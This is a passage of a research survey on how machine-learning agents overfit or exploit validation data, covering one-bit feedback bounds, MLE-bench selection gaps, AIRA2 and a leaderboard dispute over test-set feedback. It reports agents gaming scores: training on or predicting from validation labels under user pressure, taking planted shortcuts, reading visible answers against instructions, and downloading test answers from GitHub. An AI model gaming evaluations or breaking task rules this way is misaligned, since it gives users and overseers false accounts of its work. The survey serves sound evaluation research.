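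| Improvement | Possible models | Margin, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 |
| 3rd | 1,176 | 3.6 |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 |
| 5th | 211,876 | 4.2 |
| 6th | 1,906,884 | 4.5 |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

Exact scores would give a much weaker guarantee. The fiftieth model could be any of 5,001^49 models, by the count in the Kaggle section, and its margin would be about 20 points. If the harness returned one bit but set no limit on improvements, the margin would be about 6 points. Most of the gain comes from hiding the scores, and the limit of seven improvements adds a little more. The organiser has to fix both limits before the run, because choosing them afterwards to suit the result would invalidate the proof.

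*VERSE* (2026), a method for automatically improving agent harnesses, applies the same argument to other kinds of feedback. The argument depends on how much each round can add to the logarithm of the number of possible sequences. For a validation set of m tasks, one bit adds at most log 2, a score adds at most log(m + 1), and a list of which tasks got better or worse adds at most m log 3. With 100 tasks, these limits are 0.7, 4.6 and 110. An agent that gets a task-by-task report after every round can therefore learn far more about the validation set than one that gets only a total.

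The margins in the table allow for the worst case, a model with 50% accuracy, whose scores vary most from sample to sample. Bertran and colleagues also use a tighter inequality that accounts for the measured accuracy. For the final CIFAR-10 model, which is 94% accurate, it shrinks the interval from 4.7 points on either side to 2.5 below and 2.0 above. The half-widths range from 0.6 to 2.5 points across the five classification tasks. The other three tasks use measures such as log-loss that have no fixed upper limit, so they have no interval.

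On those five tasks, validation and held-out accuracy differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points, all within the intervals. The agents with exact scores hardly overfitted either, so this does not show that the single bit prevented overfitting. The benefit of the one-bit runs is a proof that, when the intervals for an early and a late checkpoint do not overlap, the improvement between them is real at the stated confidence.

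### What the guarantees leave out

The formal guarantee for output compression covers the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. If the two perform alike, the explorer's model is probably sound too, but this has not been proved. The guarantee is also weak. For a 32-token description and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the margin is about 20 points with 5,000 examples and still about 6 with 50,000. Bertran and colleagues explain that this is because the bound counts every possible string of tokens, while real descriptions use a much smaller set of technical shorthand.

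Both guarantees assume that the agent knows nothing about the validation answers at the start. A language model may have seen them during pretraining, since CIFAR-10, SST-2 and ImageNet have been public for years. Bertran and colleagues doubt that this mattered, because the explorers improved gradually instead of starting with their best model, and reproducers did worse when the description became very short. These results make wholesale memorisation unlikely, but an agent might still have remembered some answers. On ImageNet, the researchers also banned pretrained image models, which might have been trained on the validation photographs.

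Gene-Expr is useful here because a program generated the data, so there were no published answers to memorise. The agents did as well with one-bit feedback as with exact scores on that task too. Bertran and colleagues say that data collected after the language model's training cutoff would be a more direct test.

### Six validation examples, and improvements that are only luck

The smallest validation sets in the main experiments had 5,000 examples, but an agent can overfit a much smaller set without seeing any answers. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for the speed of agents that operate computers, includes an example. A coding agent looked for a way to estimate a model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. The validation set consisted of six models. The harness predicted each model's score using the other five and returned only the prediction error to the agent.

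Over 34 attempts, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, not used in the search, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00. One held-out model is weak evidence, but even without it, an error of 0.01 points after tuning on six models would not have been believable. One-bit feedback would not have provided a useful guarantee either, because with n = 6 the formula above gives a margin of 69 points at the first checkpoint.

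Even with thousands of examples, the one-bit Ladder does not guarantee that each reported improvement is real. It limits how far the best score can be from the truth, but a model slightly worse than the last one can still get a few more validation examples right by luck. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a stricter rule called REUSE, whose new feature is a significance test for every change. Bertran and colleagues' count of transcripts covers exactly the accept-or-reject decisions, so the paper is unfair to them when it suggests that earlier methods, including the one-bit Ladder, ignore what those decisions reveal.

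REUSE compares a new model with the current one only on the examples where one is right and the other wrong. If the new model is no better, it should be right on at most about half of these. REUSE accepts it only when it is right too often for this to be plausibly due to luck, and the threshold rises with the number of possible histories. Suppose each round has eight candidates, the overall error rate is 5% and half of the error budget goes to this test. If the two models disagree on 100 examples, the new one must be right on 67 of them in the first round, and on 94 in round 100 after five accepted changes.

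Sun and colleagues tested the REUSE rule on forest cover data, with a small language model proposing changes for 200 rounds. They ran the search 30 times with a validation set of 2,000 examples. For comparison, a simple loop accepted the best-scoring change whenever it beat the current model. The loop made 13 changes per run, and 75 of its roughly 390 changes brought no improvement on 50,000 held-out examples. Its final validation gain was 0.43 points too high. REUSE accepted about three changes per run, all of them real improvements.

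The final models had nearly the same true accuracy, though, with a gain of 7.04 points for the simple loop and 7.02 for REUSE. In this experiment the false improvements did almost no harm to the final model, and the stricter rule's benefit was a record of progress that people could trust.

### When the agent has the answers

In the stress test, Bertran and colleagues tried to cause overfitting. They put the validation examples and labels in the explorer's workspace and told it that its only objective was to maximise the validation score. For five tasks they also used smaller validation sets, including one of 200 images for CIFAR-10, and for two they added wrong labels that would reward memorisation.

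The agents found that training on the validation data was the surest way to raise the validation score. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. In a typical run, the two scores moved together until the explorer began using the validation examples. After that, its validation score kept rising while its held-out score stalled or fell.

The researchers next checked whether fresh agents could reproduce these models from a description, this time of up to 128 tokens. They flagged a checkpoint if the explorer's validation result was more than 5% better than the reproducer's:

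| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitted by more than 10% | 38 | 0 |
| Other checkpoints | 6 | 58 |

The perfect detection rate follows partly from the choice of thresholds. A reproducer that has never seen the validation set should score about as well on it as on any other data, so if the explorer's score is inflated by more than 10%, the reproducer will nearly always score more than 5% below it. The test could still have failed if a short description could carry the validation answers, and it did not fail. But it gives no information about inflation of two or three percent, which is enough to reorder a leaderboard. The six false alarms may be sound models that were hard to describe briefly.

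The effect did not require small validation sets or wrong labels. On the image-generation, chatbot-preference and text-prediction tasks, the researchers changed only the agents' instructions and access, and the agents still trained on the validation data. The researchers always made those two changes together, so the stress test cannot show whether an agent would train on the validation data without being ordered to maximise the score.

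### Users who keep asking for a higher score

In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied a more ordinary situation, in which a user watches only the validation score and keeps asking for a better one. They adapted 34 machine-learning tasks: 10 with tabular data, 12 with text and 12 with images. The agent's workspace contained the validation set and its labels, but the held-out test set was hidden. After each round, a simulated user reported the validation score and demanded an improvement. A run lasted up to 30 rounds and ended early if the score became perfect.

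Thirteen agents attempted each task three times, for 1,326 runs. Chen and colleagues called a run exploitative if the agent used the validation labels as a shortcut at least once instead of improving its method. They found 403 exploitative runs (30%), and every task had at least one. (The paper's conclusion gives 462, but its abstract and results section give 403.) A language model, GPT-5.4, made these judgements. It agreed with the majority of human annotators on 197 of 214 rounds, and 15 of its 17 errors were failures to detect exploitation, so the true number is probably higher.

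Chen and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 exploited the labels in 97.1% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 64.7%, while Llama 3.3 70B never did. Agents that did better on the held-out test sets also tended to exploit the labels more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after all 30. The 13 agents come from only four model families, so differences between developers may explain part of this correlation.

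For a closer look at the user's tone, the researchers ran four of the agents once on each of three tasks, which gives 12 runs per setting:

| User's tone | Runs with exploitation by round 5 | Average round of first exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | 3 of 12 | 19.67 |
| Demanding | 7 of 12 | 8.17 |
| Insistent, with many exclamation marks | 9 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Hostile, with swearing | 5 of 12 | 12.17 |

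The main experiment used the insistent tone, so its figure of 30% applies to users who push hard. As the pressure rose, agents' average rank on the held-out test sets also fell, from 0.92 with an encouraging user to 0.33 with an insistent one, on a scale where 1 is best. An agent that reaches a perfect validation score by a shortcut stops there and has little chance to improve its real model. The apparent reversal with hostile users comes from a difference of four runs and could easily be chance.

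The standard instructions told the agent that the validation file contained labels and asked it to improve the score while respecting the task's rules. They did not forbid using the labels. In the same 12-run design, the researchers tested two additions:

| Instruction | Exploitative runs |
|---|---|
| Standard | 12 of 12 |
| Treat the labels as part of a held-out test set | 9 of 12 |
| Do not use the labels for training, tuning, calibration or prediction | 1 of 12 |

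In one run with the explicit ban, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first proposed the shortcut, then reread the instruction and dropped it. It scored 0.97 on validation instead of a perfect 1.00, and its held-out score was 0.97 either way. The milder wording was easier to get around. Under that wording, Claude Opus 4.6 decided not to train on the labels but still used them to produce its answers, and scored 1.00 on validation and 0.01 on the held-out test.

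### Instructions and locked files

A later study found that instructions helped much less. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents three artificial tasks, each with a planted shortcut that raised the visible score but failed on hidden data. According to language-model judges, the agents took the shortcut in 57.1% of runs. A general warning against leakage and similar faults lowered the rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24 points, while four of the seven agents showed no significant change.

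Much of the difference between the two studies may come from the kind of shortcut available to agents. In two of the *BAITBENCH* tasks, related or nearly identical items appeared in both the training set and the visible test set. An agent could exploit this overlap using only the training labels, so a ban on using the test labels would not have stopped it. In the third task, the labels were set by coin flip, and the only way to beat 50% was to fit the visible answers. The judges found cheating in 16.3% of the runs on that task. Prasad and colleagues note that agents in these runs often read the visible answers, against their instructions, and used them to compare models. The judges counted this as cheating only if it carried over into the final solution.

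Agents sometimes use validation labels even without being pressured to. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports 312 runs in which three coding agents, running on two language models, were given the task of predicting flight delays. The rules required the agents to train on one file and evaluate on another. Five runs trained on the labelled evaluation file. Five others broke a different rule by computing features from the whole batch of flights they were scoring.

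These ten rule-breaking runs were only 3% of the total but had the seven highest scores on the held-out test set, so picking a winner by score alone would have selected one of them. The score was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a delayed flight above one that left on time. Without the ten runs, the best AUC fell from 0.829 to 0.770.

The runs that trained on the evaluation file did not overfit in the usual sense, because they also did well on held-out flights. The extra labels came from the same year as those flights and may have made the models better at predicting them. The comparison was still unfair, because those agents had used data that the others had not.

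Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend putting the evaluation labels behind an interface that returns only scores. Bertran and colleagues did this in their main experiments, and the AIRA2 research agent also works with hidden labels. Hiding the labels does not depend on the agent's cooperation, as an instruction not to read them would. However, the scores still vary by chance, which can lead an agent to choose the wrong model.

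## The gap between validation and test on MLE-bench

Several research groups have measured how much these wrong choices hurt agents' results on MLE-bench, a collection of past Kaggle contests that AI agents attempt. The standard version doesn't give the agent a validation score, so the agent has to set aside some of its labelled data, score its own models on it and decide which one to submit.

### Seventy-five contests with new test sets

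To build *MLE-bench* at OpenAI, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) started with 5,673 completed Kaggle contests, dropped the community-run ones and screened the remaining 586 by hand. They kept 75 for the benchmark and seven more for developing agents, so that nobody has to tune an agent on the 75. They estimate that an experienced engineer could write a sensible solution to each of 22 tasks in under two hours, not counting training time. Those 22 form MLE-bench Lite, which costs less to run.

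Kaggle often keeps its test answers secret even after a contest ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues made a new test set from part of Kaggle's published, labelled training data, usually a tenth, and left the rest for the agent. They checked that a sample submission scored about the same on the old and new test sets. Comparing an agent's test score with the contest's private leaderboard then shows what place the agent would have earned. They chose the private leaderboard because some human contestants had overfitted the public one.

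The answers to these new test sets have been public for years, so a language model may have been trained on them. Chan and colleagues looked for signs of this in GPT-4o and found none, though they don't claim the same for later models. GPT-4o did no better on contests whose web pages it was familiar with, and rewriting the descriptions to make the contests unrecognisable changed its medal rate only from 8.5% to 8.4%.

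A few tasks have more direct leaks. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, a study from EPFL and Apple, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) repaired four of their 30 tasks. One task gave the agent the outlines of the kidney structures it had to find. Another included a log from the reference receiver that had supplied the true positions of a moving phone, and a third left the labels in its test recordings of gestures. The fourth lacked molecular structures that the original contestants had been given. The benchmark's maintainers knew about all four faults but had postponed repairs to avoid invalidating earlier results. If only some of an agent's submissions used a leak, those would have the best test scores, but the validation scores would not show which ones they were, so the selection gap would be wider than it should be.

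Agents earn bronze, silver and gold medals by Kaggle's own thresholds. Bronze takes a place in the top 10% when a contest had at least 1,000 teams, and in the top 40% when it had fewer than 250. The medal rate is the share of runs that earn any medal. Some later papers prefer the percentile rank,

P = (N − R) / (N − 1) × 100,

where N is the number of entries on the leaderboard and R is the agent's place. In a contest with 1,001 entries, 101st place gives a percentile rank of 90.0 and no medal, while 100th place gives 90.1 and a bronze. Medal rates therefore exaggerate small differences near a threshold and miss large ones elsewhere, so a gap of ten points in medal rate is not the same thing as a gap of ten points in percentile rank.

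In the original experiments, an agent had 24 hours and one graphics processor (GPU) for each contest. It could check whether a submission file was valid as often as it liked, but the checking tool returned no score. There were still early signs of a selection problem. When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 hours per contest and graded its current choice of submission every hour, the number of medals sometimes fell. They blamed AIDE, the harness they used, for being imperfect at picking its best attempt.

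The MLE-bench paper reports that OpenAI's o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of contests with one run and 34.1% with eight. The second figure is an oracle result, because it counts a contest as a success if any of the eight runs earned a medal.

### What a perfect choice would be worth

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), a group mostly at Meta, measured the problem directly in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*. They compared four agents on MLE-bench Lite, all running on the language model DeepSeek R1. One was AIDE, which starts with several draft programs, then repeatedly has the language model repair a broken program or improve the one with the best validation score. The other three used better instructions than AIDE and differed in how they searched. One was greedy like AIDE, one used a tree search that can return to less promising programs, and one used an evolutionary search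 that keeps a population of programs and combines pairs of them.

All four took their validation scores from five-fold cross-validation. The program splits the labelled data into five parts, trains on four and computes its score on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been the validation set once. The validation score is the average of the five scores, and the agent submits the program with the best average.

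Toledo and colleagues tracked AIDE hour by hour, with 20 runs per task. Its medal rate kept rising throughout the 24 hours when judged by validation scores, but its medal rate on the test set levelled off and even fell slightly.

To find out what the misleading scores cost, they gave the agents' harness access to the test scores in two ways. In one version, test scores replaced validation scores throughout, both in steering the search and in picking the final program. This raised the medal rate of every agent:

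| Agent | Gain in medal rate from using test scores throughout |
|---|---|
| Tree search | 9.4 points |
| Evolutionary search | 12.4 |
| Greedy search | 15.0 |
| AIDE | 16.6 |

In the other version, the search ran on validation scores as usual, and test scores were used only to choose which program to submit. The gain was 9 to 11.6 points, according to the section that reports the experiment. The paper's introduction gives 9 to 13 for the same comparison, and later work quotes that range. Either gain is large, since AIDE's ordinary medal rate was 39.8% and the tree-search agent's was about 47%.

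For the tree-search and evolutionary agents, the better final choice accounted for the whole gain. Their ordinary searches had already produced programs as good as those from a search guided by the test answers, but the agents failed to pick them. For the two greedy agents, the better final choice accounted for more than 60% of the gain, and guiding the search with the test answers accounted for the rest. A greedy search keeps building on the program with the highest score so far, so one falsely high score can use up many of the remaining hours.

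Some of the 9 to 13 points is luck, as with any oracle result, so the figures are best read as an upper limit on what better selection could achieve.

The validation scores were still useful for narrowing the choice of program. Toledo and colleagues took the three programs with the highest validation scores in each run and counted the best test result among them. This raised performance by about 10%, nearly as much as choosing from the whole run, so the best program was usually among those three. But this method requires scoring all three on the test set, so an agent that used it in competition would be using the test answers. That practice later led to a dispute on the MLE-bench leaderboard.

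### Fixed splits and outside scoring in AIRA2

Much of the same group then tried to make the validation scores more trustworthy. In March 2026, Hambardzumyan and colleagues introduced AIRA2, an evolutionary agent that runs eight language-model workers in parallel, each with its own GPU. They tested it on 30 MLE-bench tasks, most of them harder than those in the Lite version. Before a search begins, the harness divides the labelled data at random into three parts:

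- The training set, with 80% of the data, is open to the agent.
- The search set, with 10%, supplies the scores that guide development. It plays the part of the validation set, and its labels stay hidden.
- The selection set, also with 10%, picks the final model when the search is over. Neither the agent nor the search ever sees its scores.

The split stays the same for every model and every repeat of the task. When a worker finishes a model, the harness scores it in a separate environment and returns only the score on the search set. For a contest with 10,000 published examples, the benchmark would typically keep 1,000 for the test set, and AIRA2 would divide the other 9,000 into 7,200 for training and two held-out sets of 900. AIRA2 never retrains the winning model on those 1,800 held-out examples, so it uses less training data than agents that train on all 9,000.

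Outside scoring also guards against bugs in the agent's own code. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe one from a contest to predict which of two chatbot answers a person preferred, or whether the person called it a tie. The agent's program stored the three outcomes as names, but set up the scoring function for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches and returned an error of 0.0, a perfect result, for any predictions. A search that ranks programs by such a score will keep that program in first place for the rest of the run.

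The researchers then ran AIRA2 without the protocol, letting agents make their own splits and report their own scores. The mean percentile ranks were:

| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the protocol | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without it | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

The paper's text reports gains of 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72, which differ from those in the table. Unequal numbers of runs may explain the difference. The full system had three runs on each of 30 tasks, or 90 in all. The medal rates reported for the version without the protocol are all multiples of 1/101, which suggests 101 runs, with more on some tasks than on others. If so, averaging over runs would give a slightly different result from averaging over tasks, and the table and the text may use different averages.

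The conclusion holds whichever figures are right. Each percentile rank has a standard error of about 4 points in the bottom half of the comparison and about 3.5 in the top half, so the standard error of a difference is roughly 5.5 points. Even the smallest reported gain, 13.0 points, is more than twice that error. Between 24 and 72 hours, AIRA2 also gained 4.2 points with the protocol and nothing without it.

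### Was the earlier overfitting only noise?

From these results, Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the "overfitting" in earlier agents was noise in the evaluation. They reason that if AIRA2 had been overfitting the search set, picking the final model by its search-set score would have worked worse as the search went on. Instead, the test results of models picked that way kept improving for 72 hours. Picking by score on the untouched selection set instead made only a marginal difference. The oracle beat the actual choice by about 4 percentile points at 24 hours and by slightly less at 72.

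This is good evidence that an agent overfits very little, at least over three days, when the labels are hidden from it and the split is fixed. It agrees with what Bertran and colleagues found when their agents received exact validation scores. It also suggests that the separate selection set helped AIRA2 little in these runs, although it used a tenth of the data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues add that overfitting may become a problem as agents get more computing power.

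The evidence about earlier agents is weaker, because removing the protocol changed several things at once. The agents calculated their own scores, chose their own splits, could see every label and could train on data that the protocol would have withheld. Changing splits and scoring bugs may well have caused the stagnation, but agents could also have caused it by training on their validation examples, as agents did in Bertran and colleagues' stress test. The protocol would have prevented that too, by hiding the labels. A run with a fixed split and visible labels would help separate the two explanations.

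The earlier decline was also less general than the AIRA2 paper implies. Toledo and colleagues saw it in AIDE over 24 hours, but their own agents kept improving in longer runs of up to five days, even though those agents still relied on scores they calculated themselves.

The disagreement is partly about what "overfitting" means. Hambardzumyan and colleagues use the word only for memorising the data, while "validation overfitting" also includes a program taking the lead because it happened to get an easy validation split.

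A fixed split makes that kind of lucky lead less likely. Suppose two models are both 80% accurate and agree on 95% of examples. If both are scored on the same 1,000 validation examples, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If each is scored on its own random 1,000, the standard deviation rises to 1.8 points because one set may be easier than the other, which makes it much harder to pick the better of two nearly equal models. Complete cross-validation mostly avoids this problem because it scores every model on all the labelled examples, but an agent that writes its own scoring code may use a different method each time.

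Hiding the test labels doesn't help if the agent can find the answers elsewhere. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent research papers, where it beat the best published result on 11. When they read the code, they judged only six of those 11 successes clean. On a task about financial questions, in one run the agent downloaded the original data set from GitHub and built a table of the test answers, which gave it a perfect score. On another task, in every winning run the agent trained on examples from the test set, which it had downloaded under the name of a validation set.

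### A fixed evaluation with a falling held-out score

Inconsistent scoring may not be the whole problem. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (Ding, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) gives some reason to doubt that a fixed evaluation would solve it. In the study, agents design the training of a small language model, for example by selecting its training data. The harness fixes everything else, trains the model, calculates the scores and keeps the held-out results from the agents.

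In one task, the agents had to choose 384 worked solutions from a pool of 3,840 to improve the small model's mathematics. Their feedback came from AIME24, 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. The main score was the share of problems for which at least one of 32 sampled answers was correct. The held-out tests included AIME25, from the following year. The researchers ran the search three times, with up to 15 selection strategies in each run, and tracked the held-out score of whichever model was leading.

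Late in the search, the average AIME24 score rose from 47.8% to 54.4%, while the average AIME25 score fell from its peak of 46.7% to 41.1%. That was still well above the 33.3% from choosing training examples at random, so the agents had found something useful, but the last part of the search seems to have made the model worse on new problems. Ding and colleagues call this pattern consistent with overfitting the search signal.

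Changing splits and faulty self-reports cannot explain the decline, because the agents controlled neither. The decline may still be due to chance, since on a set of 30 problems it amounts to fewer than two problems per run. If two equally good models gave different results on six of the 30 problems, their scores would typically differ by about 8 points in one run, and by about 5 points in an average of three independent runs. The researchers also measured the decline from the highest point on the curve, and a curve that only moved up and down at random would usually end below its peak too.

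The study's other comparisons gave mixed results. Tripling the number of agents directing the research raised the scores that the agents could see. The average held-out score rose from 29.0% to 31.6% on a programming task, but fell from 30.0% to 29.3% when the agents designed rewards for training on mathematics.

These results are compatible with AIRA2's, because a search set of several hundred or several thousand examples can support a long search, while luck can greatly affect scores on a set of 30 problems. Ding and colleagues also used the 30 problems both to pick the best saved version of each model during training and to compare the strategies. Their experiment shows that a fixed, externally scored validation set can still be too small for the number of choices made with it.

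### Independent attempts and one long session

Brilliantov and colleagues encountered the selection gap while studying whether the elaborate search procedures in systems like AIRA2 still help, now that language models can run code and fix their own mistakes. Their main experiments used the model GLM 5.2 on 29 of AIRA2's 30 tasks, in the original versions with the faults described above. Every method had 24 hours and one GPU.

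Most of the methods used sessions of up to six hours, in which an agent produced one submission and reported its own validation score. The researchers combined these sessions in four ways. Independent attempts all started from scratch. A chain always tried to improve the latest solution, and a greedy search tried to improve the one with the best validation score. The fourth method balanced pursuing branches with good scores against exploring branches it had rarely tried. The researchers compared these methods with Malena, a single agent that worked for the whole 24 hours and could register any number of submissions.

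The mean percentile ranks for each method were:

| Method | Self-selected | Oracle | Selection gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long session (Malena) | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 (0.8–3.2) |
| Chain | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 (1.4–2.9) |
| Greedy search | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 (1.0–5.1) |
| Balanced search | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 (2.5–5.4) |
| Independent attempts | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 (4.3–9.6) |

The long session and the independent attempts had almost the same oracle result, so nearly all of the five-point difference between their self-selected results came from how well the agent chose among its models. In the long session, the agent chose well even though it could see the labels and reported its own scores. An agent can therefore choose well without AIRA2's protocol, at least with this language model and over one day.

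Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in whether the scores are comparable. The long session tends to keep one validation split and one set of scoring code, so its scores are on the same scale. Independent attempts each design their own validation, so an attempt with an easy split can score higher than a better model with a hard one. The researchers did not test this hypothesis. If it is correct, the gap should grow with the number of different validation methods among the submissions, even if the number of submissions stays the same.

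The same pattern may also arise because a long session spends much of its time refining one solution, so many of its submissions are alike and the oracle has little to choose between. Independent attempts vary more, which gives the oracle more real differences to exploit, as well as more lucky test scores. The chain has a small gap and the lowest oracle result, which fits this explanation. A small gap alone is therefore not enough to tell good selection from a narrow search.

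Some further runs also support the hypothesis, but not conclusively. On 14 repaired tasks of intermediate difficulty, the gap in 24-hour runs was 2.8 points for one session and 4.0 for three running in parallel. In 12-hour runs with time reminders, it was 4.3 points for one session and 10.6 for three. The three sessions worked separately and presumably set up separate validation splits, which would fit the hypothesis, but they also produced a wider range of solutions. Letting the three agents message each other widened the gap from 4.0 to 9.7 points in the 24-hour runs but narrowed it from 10.6 to 7.1 in the 12-hour runs. The researchers give no intervals for these gaps, so the differences may be mostly noise.

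### Three attempts to narrow the gap

Brilliantov and colleagues also tried three remedies on the independent attempts, with a total budget of 12 hours. The first added strict validation guidelines to the agent's instructions, mainly to prevent leakage. The second began with a session that built a simple solution and a careful validation split, and all later attempts started from that workspace but remained independent. In the third, the harness set aside a validation set with hidden labels, using the same split every time, much as AIRA2 does.

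| Version | Self-selected | Oracle | Selection gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 (3.7–7.4) |
| Strict guidelines | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 (0.9–7.3) |
| Shared starting point | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 (1.1–2.9) |
| Hidden validation set | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 (2.4–5.9) |

The strict guidelines gave the best self-selected result, but by only 1.1 points, and the intervals overlap almost completely. The shared starting point reduced the selection gap most, but it did so by lowering the oracle result by nearly five points. Its self-selected result was the worst of the remedies and slightly worse than with no remedy, so the selection gap alone is a poor basis for comparing them.

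The hidden validation set is the most informative of the three because it gave every attempt the same split. If incomparable scores were the main cause of the gap, this should have removed much of it, but the gap shrank by only about one point. The intervals are wide enough to allow for a larger effect, and holding out the set left less data for training. Still, the result counts against the researchers' explanation, and the shared starting point may have helped more by making solutions similar than by making scores comparable. Brilliantov and colleagues say the experiment is too small for strong conclusions.

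This result is also hard to reconcile with AIRA2, where a similar protocol added 15 points at 24 hours on nearly the same tasks. The most likely reason is that the two systems use their scores differently. AIRA2 builds each new generation of models on the ones with the best scores, so a false score can misdirect days of work on eight GPUs. Independent attempts don't use each other's scores, so a false score can matter only at the end, when the harness picks the winner. The language models also differed, and GLM 5.2 may have made fewer mistakes in scoring its own work than the Gemini 3.0 Pro agents in AIRA2. Nobody has yet run both kinds of search with the same language model, with and without hidden labels.

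## The dispute over test-set feedback on the MLE-bench leaderboard

Toledo and colleagues showed their agents the MLE-bench test scores as an experiment, to measure how much the agents would gain from always choosing their best solution. In early 2026, two teams entered the benchmark's public leaderboard with agents that had used test information. OpenAI's maintainers moved both entries to a separate table. A GitHub user then argued that other entries still on the main leaderboard had also used test information.

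### Entrants hold the answers

The leaderboard is a table on the benchmark's GitHub page. Entrants run their agents on their own machines, grade the results themselves and send the grading reports to the maintainers in a pull request. They need the test answers to grade the results, so a preparation script creates the answer files on their machines.

The benchmark's software offers two ways to check a submission. The tool meant for agents returns only whether the file is valid. A second command, meant for people, prints the test score, the medal thresholds and any medal won. No technical barrier stops a harness from running the second command during a search. If the search uses the result, the test set becomes a validation set and no held-out test set is left.

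### Two entries set apart

One of the two teams had published its code. In *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*, hundredwz (2026) submitted three runs of LoongFlow, an evolutionary agent that won medals in 62.66% of the contests. The user AtrixTang read the code and objected that LoongFlow graded every new program against the test answers and used that score as its fitness, the measure by which the search chooses which programs to keep and develop. AtrixTang added that the LoongFlow team had acknowledged this in an earlier GitHub issue. The team did not reply in the submission thread.

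AtrixTang argued that Kaggle contestants have to choose a model without seeing private scores, and that an agent that doesn't face this risk is searching an answer key. AtrixTang also wrote that test feedback removes the possibility of overfitting, but the agent can still overfit the test set. Nobody will notice, because there are no other data to check it on.

Another user, JunnHuo, was more worried about entries without public code, since any of them might use test scores in the same way. JunnHuo suggested marking on the leaderboard whether an entry's code was open and whether its method avoided test feedback. AtrixTang thought a label was too weak and asked for a separate "Oracle / Skyline" track. The maintainer, joe-needham, answered that entrants did not have to publish code or full methods and that the leaderboard already had a column for source code. joe-needham accepted the submission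 on 20 February 2026.

The other entry, Disarray, combined four language models and had a medal rate of 77.78%, the highest on the leaderboard. Its team reported using test-set feedback but published no code, so outsiders cannot tell whether the feedback guided the search or only determined when it stopped.

The maintainers first added a "Known Leakage" column and ticked it only for Disarray and LoongFlow. According to its footnote, they tick the column when authors themselves note that their agent uses leaked test labels. An entry without a tick therefore had no such admission from its authors, but it had not necessarily passed a check for leakage. Later, in pull request 130, the maintainers moved both entries to an "Additional Submissions" table.

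### Issue 138

On 23 March 2026, a user called timeleft-- opened issue 138 on the benchmark's GitHub page, under the title "The Leaderboard Separation in PR #130 Is Inconsistently Applied". It is among the fairness concerns that Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, cite in explaining why the leaderboard later stopped taking submissions. After reading the published code and papers for every entry, timeleft-- compared four of them:

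| Entry | Medal rate | Use of test information, according to timeleft-- | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarray | 77.78% | Reported by its team, mechanism unknown | Separate |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 | 64.44% | Test score and medal rank every program | Main |
| LoongFlow | 62.66% | Test score guides the search and ends it | Separate |
| Leeroo (KAPSO) | 50.67% | Every valid submission graded, a medal ends the run | Main |

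The most serious allegation concerned Famou-Agent, which had three entries on the main board, including the one in first place. In the team's repository, timeleft-- found a program that graded each candidate on the test set and computed its fitness as

1 / (1 + e^(−s)) + b.

Here s is the test score, with its sign reversed if lower is better, and b is 0 without a medal, 1 for bronze, 2 for silver and 3 for gold. The first term always lies between 0 and 1. A program with any medal therefore outranks every program without one, and the test score decides the order within each group. A search that uses this formula optimizes directly for medals.

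The Famou-Agent team had denied using test scores, writing in the discussion of its submission, as timeleft-- quotes it, that its agent used "feedback solely from an independently partitioned validation set". timeleft-- replied that no version of the team's repository, across 86 recorded changes, contained code for scoring on a validation set. The repository was empty from 15 March, some weeks after people began raising concerns about test feedback, though older copies survived. The team had since published nothing to support its statement.

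This is strong evidence about the code in the repository but weaker evidence about the entries, because the published program may not be the one that produced the leaderboard results. BenMyoung, in *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results*, a submission discussed below, said that the link for Famou-Agent 2.0 led to the first version of the agent. Two of the three entries, at 59.56% and 64.44%, are from version 2.0. Releasing the validation code, or logs from the submitted runs, would have done much to settle the question.

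The facts about KAPSO, listed on the leaderboard as Leeroo, are undisputed. Its paper states that a run stops early if it wins any medal according to the benchmark's grading software, and timeleft-- found the same rule in KAPSO's code.

Of the 28 entries on the main board, timeleft-- counted 15 with a complete published implementation, 8 with partial material and 5 with no code or technical report. The table in the same issue instead shows 9 with partial material and 4 with no code, though 2 of those 4 had a paper. It lists test feedback for 4 entries (the three from Famou-Agent and the one from Leeroo), no test feedback for 21, and 3 as impossible to verify. For 6 of the 21, timeleft-- had only a paper or report to check.

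### How much a score reveals, and how much a medal flag

Even timeleft--, who wanted all the entries back on one board, called steering a search by test scores fundamentally different from using a yes-or-no flag. A small example shows what the difference is. Suppose an agent makes four submissions to a contest in which bronze requires 85.0% accuracy on the test set:

| Submission | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Medal |
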